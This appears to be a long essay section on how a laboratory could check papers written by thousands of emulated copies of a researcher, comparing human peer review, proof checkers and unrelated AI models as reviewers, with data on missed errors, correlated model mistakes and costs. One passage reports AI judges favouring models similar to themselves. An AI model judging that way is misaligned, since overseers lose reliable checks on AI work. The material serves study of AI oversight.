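For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a trial in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, of whom 203 replied. Reviewers who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who asked for revisions and 17% for the 15 who recommended acceptance. The results did not support the paper's conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice this.

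In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor making reviewers sign their reports significantly changed how many they found. Reviewers who did not see the names were less likely to recommend rejection, the opposite of what happened when Huber and colleagues hid a Nobel laureate's name. Hiding the author can therefore change the verdict, in a direction that depends on who the author is, without helping reviewers find more errors.

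Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report the largest of these studies in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent all three to 607 *BMJ* reviewers over the course of the study. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of academic publishing.

| Trial | Major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
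|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Training made little difference. Schroter and colleagues had randomly assigned the reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, shows that trained reviewers found about three major errors in the paper they reviewed after the training period, and untrained reviewers about two. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, notes in its summary that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly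 improve error detection.

These miss rates of about 70% are probably higher than a well-paid reviewer's would be. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid and spent about two hours on a paper, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may not list the rest. Results from clinical trials also don't carry over directly to alignment research. Still, a laboratory would be unwise to assume that its own reviewers do much better until it has tested them.

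Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If each missed 70% of major errors independently, it would take nine reviewers to bring the share missed by all of them below 5%. But some errors are harder to find than others, so the real number is higher. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers and were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study, so a tenth reviewer from the same pool would probably report the randomisation error again.

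### When two committees judge the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

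These figures measure agreement, not correctness. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers for their long reference lists. They also fitted a model that splits each score into a part common to all reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The common and personal parts varied by almost exactly the same amount. Cortes and Lawrence call the common part objective quality, but it would also include any bias that every reviewer shared. An emulated Joan could score well on the common part by writing the kind of paper the whole field likes.

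The 2021 experiment does give some evidence of missed errors. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the committees why they had disagreed. Nearly half of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. The organisers judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and rejected them. Nobody knows how many such flaws both committees missed.

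The two committees also flagged mostly different papers for ethical review. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three in common. Both committees drew on the same pool of reviewers, so even a second review from the same pool can turn up a concern that nobody raised the first time. These figures don't show how many of the flags were false alarms.

### Diversity and ability

A laboratory that can afford ten outside reviewers must choose between the ten best and ten who differ from one another. The paper usually cited in favor of choosing reviewers who differ is Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), which contains a simulation and a theorem.

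In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and solvers try to reach a point with a high value. Each solver has an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. She tries each step in turn, moves if the point there has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps helps. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such solvers. A group works as a relay, with each member starting where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve on the result. Groups of ten solvers chosen at random reached 94.5 on average, while the ten who did best alone reached 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

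The theorem needs several conditions:

- All solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, and none of them ever moves to a worse one.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, the pool of possible solvers contains someone who can improve on it.
- One kind of solver is better on average than every other kind.

Hong and Page then draw a large population at random from the pool. They show that for some population size and some group size, a random group does better than an equally large group of the population's best individuals.

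The proof depends on a large enough population containing many copies of the best solver. The group of best individuals then consists entirely of her copies, so it gets stuck wherever she does. A large enough random group contains every kind of solver, so by the third condition someone can always improve the solution until it is the best one.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it. She argued that the repaired version is nearly trivial, because its conditions already guarantee that the random group succeeds and the group of clones fails. She also thought that their simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which are well known in computer science, rather than those of diversity.

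Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random selection helps in the model because it tends to produce diverse groups. That seems right about the simulation, but it doesn't make the result general. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) varied how random the landscape was and found that groups of the best solvers could do better than diverse ones on smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values and skill carries over from one problem to the next.

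Thompson is right that the theorem is little help to a university deciding whom to hire, since no university chooses between a varied department and ten clones of its best professor. But a laboratory with an emulated Joan does face something like that choice, so the proof's odd assumption of clones is realistic there.

The first condition fails. In Hong and Page's model, everybody recognises a better solution as soon as one member finds it. When an outsider says that Joan's grader rewards hedging, her copies may not see this as an improvement, and then the relay stops. The third condition can fail too, if everyone in the field takes benchmarks at face value. So the theorem supports varied reviewers for problems where people can recognise a good answer, such as finding a bug or a counterexample, but offers less support where they disagree about what a good answer is.

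### Criticism from rival standpoints

The philosopher Helen Longino starts from that kind of disagreement. Like Duhem, she holds in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence bears on a hypothesis only through background assumptions, and she adds that people who share an assumption tend not to notice it. In one of her examples, anthropologists who believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted chipped stones from early human sites as hunting tools, while those who gave the main role to women's gathering interpreted them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones fit both accounts, and the assumption behind the hunting account was noticed when people who didn't share it offered the gathering account.

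Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities more than of individuals. To be objective, a community needs public places for criticism and must change its views in response. Its members must share some standards that critics can appeal to, and they need roughly equal intellectual authority, so that a view doesn't prevail because of who holds it. A laboratory in which thousands of Joans write the papers and decide which objections to accept would meet few of these conditions, even with excellent outside reviewers.

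Nobody can listen to every dissenter, and Longino's conditions give no rule for choosing which ones to pay. People with different backgrounds may also share the assumption that needs checking. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from two universities and made the same mistakes about angles. A physicist and an economist may both accept a benchmark's title as a description of what it measures.

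It is probably more effective to choose reviewers who are likely to disagree with the particular paper. The organiser can ask people from other fields to list the assumptions its conclusion depends on, then recruit someone who has publicly rejected one of them. Joan's copies should not write the list because they would miss the same assumptions she does.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, agree in advance what each result would mean, and often appoint a neutral arbiter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice after he grew tired of exchanges in which each side only defended itself.

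One of Kahneman's own disputes shows how well this can work. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau. The two sides reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Income and Emotional Well-being: A Conflict Resolved* (2023) they reported that happiness levels off above about $100,000, but only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. Most people had scored near the top of Kahneman's original scale, so it could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not of happiness. Two eminent researchers had made the same kind of mistake as Joan, misreading what their questionnaire measured, and it took a critic with different data to find it.

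Other collaborations have been less conclusive. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed to. The results contradicted important predictions of each, but neither camp gave up its theory. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics for eight weeks. Neither group had moved much by the end, when the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

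So the method works best when the dispute depends on something that both sides can observe soon. Joan's dispute with a critic of her benchmark does, because they can agree on what a model that had learned to hedge would do and then test for it. A dispute about systems that don't exist yet may last as long as the one about AI risk. Copies of Joan can easily argue her side, but a living person who disagrees with her has to argue the other, because a copy instructed to play the critic would raise only the objections that Joan can imagine.

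### Too few reviewers

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent a mean of 108.5 minutes per review without training and 116.9 minutes with it. A survey published in 2018 by Publons, a service for recording reviews, found a median of five hours across many fields. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated in *A Billion-Dollar Donation* that researchers spent more than 100 million hours reviewing for journals in 2020. They valued the time of reviewers in the United States alone at over $1.5 billion.

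Journals already struggle to find reviewers. Cotton and colleagues (2025) tested paying reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine*. Of the researchers invited without pay, 48% agreed to review. An offer of $250 raised this to only 53%, and the paid reviews were not noticeably better. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025, and has had to recruit reviewers at a similar pace. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that its decisions had become less consistent between 2014 and 2021, which is mildly encouraging for other efforts to recruit reviewers quickly.

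Ten thousand copies of Joan could overwhelm any such pool. If each wrote one paper a week, and each paper got three five-hour reviews, the reviews would take 150,000 hours a week, or full-time work for 3,750 people. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, they would cost $22.5 million a week. A laboratory with fifty full-time reviewers could cover about 133 of the 10,000 papers. The seeded-error trials suggest that a hard paper may need closer to a full week of one reviewer's time. At that rate the laboratory could cover fifty papers, and errors may also collect in the papers that nobody reads.

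### Where human judgement is worth its price

The laboratory has few hours of human review available and should not spend many of them on measured results and derivations. A reviewer who reads Joan's draft cannot tell that a copy took the 91% figure from the wrong column unless she also opens the data, and rerunning the analysis takes less effort. A proof checker would reject an incorrect proof that a NeurIPS committee can miss.

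People are more useful for checking extrapolations. Someone who has deployed models may know that conversations last for hours, while Joan's test lasted for only one question. But reviewers who all work on today's systems may share a mistaken expectation about future ones, in which case their agreement would add little evidence.

Outsiders matter most when checking interpretation, even though they often fail. If 68% of reviewers overlook an unsupported conclusion, as in the migraine trial, three independent reviewers would all overlook it 31% of the time. Three copies of Joan who each miss 95% of the errors in her blind spot would all miss such an error 86% of the time. An outsider can also suggest a rival explanation that nobody at the laboratory had considered, which an experimenter can then test.

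The choice of research question needs human review even more. No experiment or proof can show that Joan should have studied deception by AI agents instead of honesty in conversation, but a person with concerns that don't appear in her papers can at least argue that she should have. Reviewers will disagree about such choices, as the NeurIPS committees did about which papers to accept, and a vote would settle little. They may also all work in a field that neglects the same problem, and then someone outside the field has to raise the objection.

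## Review by unrelated AI models

Copies of Joan might write 10,000 papers in a week, of which fifty full-time reviewers could read about 133. AI models could read all 10,000 for a few dollars per paper. Copies of Joan could do the same, but an outside model would ideally share neither Joan's own errors nor those of the language model that imitates her.

### What "unrelated" requires

Developers of language models usually start by training a base model to predict a very large amount of text. They then turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, which uses examples, ratings and automatically graded tasks. Models that share a developer or a base model belong to the same model family.

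The reviewing model should have a different developer, base model and post-training from the model that imitates Joan. Neither should have been trained on the other's outputs, because a model trained on another's answers can learn the other's mistakes. A different brand name isn't enough, since a company can build its product on another company's base model.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether two models meet these conditions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on public leaderboards. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A laboratory should therefore compare candidate reviewers' mistakes directly rather than rely on what developers disclose.

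Even models that meet every condition will have learned from much of the same public text. If Joan is respected enough to emulate, that text includes her papers, her students' papers and blog posts that explain her benchmark. A model from another developer may have learned from hundreds of documents that treat the benchmark as a measure of honesty and hardly any that question it. The model could then accept her interpretation for the same reason her students would.

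Models seem to have absorbed a lot of the machine-learning literature. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) altered recent papers to misdescribe the work they cited, then had models review them without looking anything up. With detailed instructions, three models together found 47% of these errors in machine-learning papers, but only 17% in astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the difference arose because the machine-learning errors were easier, and attribute the rest to the models' familiarity with machine learning. That familiarity helps a reviewer notice when a paper misdescribes earlier work, but not when the earlier work itself was wrong.

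A laboratory could test for this by giving a model two versions of a paper that contains Joan's error, one in her usual vocabulary and one that gives the benchmark an invented name. If the model flags the error only in the second version, it has probably learned to accept her benchmark.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues' main result is that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

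Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first leaderboard, agreement was also about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, after allowing for a shared developer. The strongest model from another company may therefore be a less independent reviewer than a weaker one.

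The chance figures probably make the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. An option that reflects a common misconception would attract people as well. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, particularly for accurate models, because two models that both chose the truly correct answer would count as making the same error.

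This measure also differs from the joint miss rate. It describes whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong. Two models could each fail on 20% of questions and both fail on only 4%, as independence predicts, yet give the same wrong answer whenever both fail. That would matter to someone who treats agreement as a sign of truth, but it matters less when a reviewer either notices a flaw or doesn't.

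Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a measure of similarity that takes account of both the models' accuracy and which wrong answers they give. It has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Language models assign a probability to each option. The observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to those probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities they give the correct option, and every question has *m* options, it equals

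*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1).

The first term covers agreement on the right answer and the second covers agreement on a wrong one. For two models that each average 80% on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.10/0.35, or about 0.28. Independent models score 0 and models that always give the same answer with certainty score 1.

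Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, including models from other families, and the effect remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

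Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A laboratory whose emulated researcher runs on the best available model may have only weaker models as outside reviewers, and should expect some of their objections to be mistaken for this reason.

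### What a panel of models is worth

Using several unrelated models should help if their errors differ enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people gave counted as correct. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes.

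The majority verdict of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge did better than the panel. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Choosing judges from different model families made little difference. Errors correlated at 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

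Human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same data, but this comparison favours people. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from those that people had given each item. More importantly, the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct, and the comparison cannot reveal blind spots that people share.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. A panel of ten, made up of five small open models with two prompts each, was equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 92% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the small models. But its members' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

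The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. The formula for the joint miss rate implies that two judges that each err on 8% of cases, with errors correlated at 0.56, both err on about 4.8% of cases. If the second judge is instead an open model that errs on 34% of cases, with a correlation of 0.07, both err on about 3.6%. The much weaker judge is therefore slightly better as a second check, but it disagrees with the first far more often, and someone has to settle each disagreement.

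These figures may exaggerate how much strong models have in common. If a few reference labels are wrong, accurate judges will all appear to err on those items. When a judge errs on only 8% of cases, even a small number of wrong labels could account for a noticeable part of the correlation.

Adding the small open models to the panel didn't always improve its verdicts. A mixed panel of six leading models and five open ones was worth 3.8 independent votes, twice as many as the six leading models alone. On one dataset, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a dataset about safety, where all the judges did worse, the mixed panel was right more often than the three models, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

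Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used Kohli's type of task with a panel of 32 models. By the same calculation, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They also measured how closely the spread of the models' answers matched the spread of people's answers, which doesn't assume a single right answer. The 32 models matched the human spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels would, and extrapolation suggests that adding more such models would hardly help.

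Li and colleagues improved small panels. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of the top six with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were more diverse and slightly more accurate, because the removed judges had mostly duplicated one another.

| Panel | Judges | Task | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.2–2.5 |
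| Kohli, same judges | 9 | Which response is better | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | Which response is better | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | Which response is better | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, mixed | 11 | Which response is better | 3.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.0–2.2 |

These are all quick judgements with two or three possible answers. But a reviewer of a research paper has to find the flaw, which others can check once it is described. The panels in the table decided by majority, so a single judge who was right could not persuade the rest. The panels' low worth is therefore a reason not to count approvals, but it doesn't show that several AI reviewers would find the same flaws in a paper.

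### When a second family helps

The best evidence for using a model from another family comes from problems with definite answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. In the main comparison, 21 of the models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families.

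Lu and colleagues measured how much a solver would improve if it kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution. Suppose the solver gets 60% of problems right, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 54 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the verifier accepted 60% of the wrong solutions, the gain would be only 9 points.

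Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from verifiers in other families. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The gain was also smaller when the solver and verifier gave more similar answers. Gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks.

Part of the explanation may be that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a further check by the same model adds less. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, compared with 1 to 2% for two older model families.

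This is compatible with Kohli's finding that family made little difference. Lu and colleagues compared verification by other families with self-verification, which is the relevant comparison for a laboratory that would otherwise use another copy of Joan. Their largest models had 72 billion parameters, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that leading models share more errors than smaller ones. A reviewer from another family is probably better than a copy, but the laboratory has to measure how much better on the kind of work the reviewer will check.

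### What AI reviewers catch in papers

Zubeldia and colleagues have done that for errors with a definite answer. They took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the models' training data, and made three altered copies of each. Each copy had up to four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one "general" error, such as a method that contradicts the results. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant. In one abstract, for example, they changed the number of dwarf galaxies studied from 14 to 140.

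Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Some were single models given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or almost 6,000 words of instructions. Others were agents that could run code and fetch papers. One of these, Skepthical, is Zubeldia and colleagues' own system. It combines models from three developers with programs that check formulas and arithmetic, and it always retrieves cited papers to check the claims it has selected. The table gives the share of errors that four of the systems found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

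| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4% / 0% | 13% / 4% | 2% / 11% | 27% / 29% | 12% / 11% |

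With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small open models that other researchers had trained to review papers found less than 3%. A model unrelated to Joan is therefore not necessarily a useful reviewer. Newer models already existed when the study appeared, and current ones may do better.

Tools helped when the reviewer used them. With the long instructions, running code raised Claude's detection of numerical errors in astrophysics by 12 percentage points and of mathematical errors by 16. In machine learning, where the papers contained fewer equations, there was no clear gain. Claude Code could also fetch cited papers but never did in the astrophysics runs, where Skepthical, which was required to fetch them, found far more of the citation errors. Most of the citation errors Skepthical missed were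 in claims it had not selected for checking.

The long instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate from 29% to 61% in astrophysics and from 34% to 73% in machine learning. They also roughly halved the number of general objections, which were rarely wrong. A laboratory could have people from outside Joan's school write the instructions, and in a second review simply ask a model what is wrong with the paper.

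On unaltered copies, all the capable systems had false-alarm rates below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, most stayed below 10%, but single models with long instructions reached 12 to 23%. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% wrong in astrophysics and 67% wrong in machine learning.

These rates are less certain than the detection rates. AI models decided whether each review had found the planted error. One of the study's authors checked 132 of those decisions and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had credited a review with finding an error it had missed. Nobody checked the false alarms in this way, and the AI judges often disagreed about them. Skepthical's mathematics module decided which mathematical objections were wrong, including those Skepthical had raised. If the module fails to recognize some kinds of error, it could reject other systems'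 correct objections.

Zubeldia and colleagues also compared which errors the systems found. In astrophysics, the correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with long instructions was 0.27, well below the 0.56 between leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' preference task. Skepthical missed 29% of the errors and Claude Code missed 39%. If the misses were independent, the two systems together would miss 11.5% of the errors. With a correlation of 0.27, they would miss about 17.5%. The low correlation is encouraging, particularly as Skepthical itself uses Claude for part of its work. For citation errors, the correlation was almost zero, but the two together would still miss about 40% because each is poor at finding such errors.

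### Why planted errors may flatter AI reviewers

An AI model also planted the errors in this study, and reviewing models with similar training are likely to look for the kinds of mistakes it planted. Errors that all the models tend to overlook would be neither planted nor caught, so the measured miss rate would be too low.

There is some evidence against a narrower version of this worry, that models are especially good at finding errors planted by their own family. Claude planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini planted the machine learning errors. If the worry were right, Gemini should have improved most from astrophysics to machine learning. With long instructions, Gemini improved by 14 percentage points, Claude by 19 and GPT-5.5 by 20. But this comparison would not reveal an advantage that all three share.

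The planted errors were also easier to find because of how the model made them. It changed a single passage each time, so the rest of the paper often contradicted the error. A reviewer who knew no astronomy could notice that the abstract mentions 140 galaxies and the table lists 14. But when Joan treats a benchmark score as if it were honesty, she does so in the title, the method and the conclusion, so no passage contradicts another.

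Even among the planted errors, those that required comparing passages could be harder to find than trivial ones. In astrophysics papers, the capable systems found an average of 54% of typos and similar slips, but only 41% of a group of errors that included methods inconsistent with the results and references to evidence missing from the paper. In machine learning papers, they found 71% and 45%, respectively.

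FLAWS (2025), an earlier benchmark by Xi, Rao and colleagues, also uses synthetic errors in machine-learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues note that it doesn't measure false alarms on unaltered papers either.

### Human and AI reviewers compared

Studying mistakes that authors made by accident avoids some of these problems. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from two runs of GPT-5, one to find mistakes and one to remove false alarms. They applied it to 2,500 published papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half in mathematics.

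Bianchi and colleagues then examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. All the papers had passed peer review, so human reviewers probably failed to report most of the confirmed mistakes, although authors may have introduced some in the final version. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 potentially substantive, meaning that they could affect a result or seriously mislead a reader.

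These figures don't show how many mistakes the checker missed. To estimate that, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of them, doing best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

Reviewers in the medical trials found only 25 to 34% of the planted errors, but they had a broader task than Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker, so the figures don't show that AI reviewers are twice as good. The medical errors included faulty randomisation and conclusions that the data did not support. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore experimental design and to report only mistakes with a clear right answer, so it would also have ignored much of what reviewers criticised in the papers written by the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

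A fair comparison would give people and models the same papers, with errors of every kind, and record which errors only the people found, which only the models found and which both missed. Authors from outside Joan's school should supply some of the errors. A laboratory needs those counts to decide whether its next reviewer should be a person or another model.

### What AI review costs

A review by a single model cost Zubeldia and colleagues about 50 cents and took one or two minutes. Claude Code with long instructions cost $1.73 and Skepthical $2.41, with a wait of about 24 minutes. Three five-hour human reviews at $150 an hour would cost $2,250. Testing reviewers is also affordable, since planting the errors, running the reviews and judging the results cost about $930 in model fees for both fields together.

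Most of the expense is the time people spend checking the models' objections. Skepthical raised 106 on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, a paper takes about 70 minutes and costs $177, more than seventy times as much as the model review. For 10,000 papers a week, the models would cost about $24,000 and the people about $1.8 million. That is far less than full human review, but it still requires almost 300 full-time reviewers.

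False alarms would take up little of that time. At ten minutes each, they would take about two minutes per paper for Skepthical and nine for Bianchi and colleagues' checker. But the most common false alarms are wrong objections to proofs, and each of these could easily take an hour. Most of the remaining time would go to objections that are correct but unimportant.

Letting the checker decide which objections matter would save time, but would also let serious errors through. The checker marked only 62 of the 86 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues considered potentially substantive, so anyone who read only the marked ones would have missed 24. Copies of Joan could correct a wrong total or a broken reference, but they should not decide which objections are minor.

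### Which claims to give to AI reviewers

AI reviewers are well suited to checking measured results. They found most of the planted numerical errors, and a reviewer that can run code can repeat the calculation. They would probably notice if Joan's draft gave 91% in one place and 81% in another, but if it gave 91% throughout, they would need the data to check the figure.

The AI reviewers also found most of the mathematical errors, but for an important derivation a proof checker is more reliable and doesn't raise wrong objections that people then have to investigate. An AI reviewer is more useful for the many derivations that nobody has formalised. It might also check whether a formal statement matches the sentence it is supposed to express, though Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test this.

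Some planted errors were extrapolations, such as one that extended a result about a single type of black-hole system to "all classes of compact binary inspirals". Reviewers often caught extrapolations this blatant. Joan's claim that her method will work on a model a hundred times larger is harder to assess, because nothing in her paper contradicts it. Assessing it requires knowledge of how such methods behave on larger models, and a reviewer that learned this from the same papers as Joan may make the same optimistic prediction.

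There is little direct evidence on interpretation. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left it out because it has no answer key. In the panel studies, strong models often made the same wrong judgement, so approval from three leading models should count for little more than approval from one. Their objections may still be valuable. A laboratory could ask many different models, including weaker ones, how the honesty score might rise without the model becoming more honest. One useful answer is enough, and an experiment can test it, so nobody has to trust the model that suggested it.

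AI reviewers are least likely to be independent when they judge the choice of research question. A model learns which problems are considered important in a field largely from the field's publications, and if Joan helped to set those priorities, the model will have learned them partly from her. It can list problems that her papers don't mention, but a person with different concerns should decide whether any of them would have been a better use of the year.

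## Combining the checks: coverage, cost and what gets through

Each check works well on some kinds of claim and hardly at all on others, so a laboratory that relies on emulated researchers needs several. The table summarises what each tends to catch. The prices in the last row are rough.

| Kind of claim | Experiments | Machine-checked proofs | Living reviewers | Unrelated AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
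| Measured result | Most errors, if an outsider reruns the test | Wrong arithmetic only | Few errors, unless they open the data | Most numerical slips and contradictions |
| Derivation | A counterexample, with luck | Every wrong step, once the formal statement is right | Some wrong steps | Most wrong steps, with some false alarms |
| Extrapolation | Failures under the conditions tested | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the stated premises | Differences from real use that the author ignored | Blatant overreach |
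| Interpretation | A false reading, once somebody has proposed a rival | A change of definition, if somebody reads the definitions | Rival explanations, though reviewers miss many | Some rival explanations |
| Choice of question | Nothing | Nothing | Neglected alternatives | A list of alternatives, mostly from the existing literature |
| Cost | $1,800 to $12,000 to repeat a small result, far more for a large model | Little for a short derivation, perhaps $12,000 a page for hard mathematics | $2,250 for three five-hour reviews | Up to about $2.50 a paper, plus about $177 to check the objections |

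Measured results and derivations each have a check that catches nearly everything, while an interpretation usually needs a reviewer and an experiment in combination.

### One report, five claims

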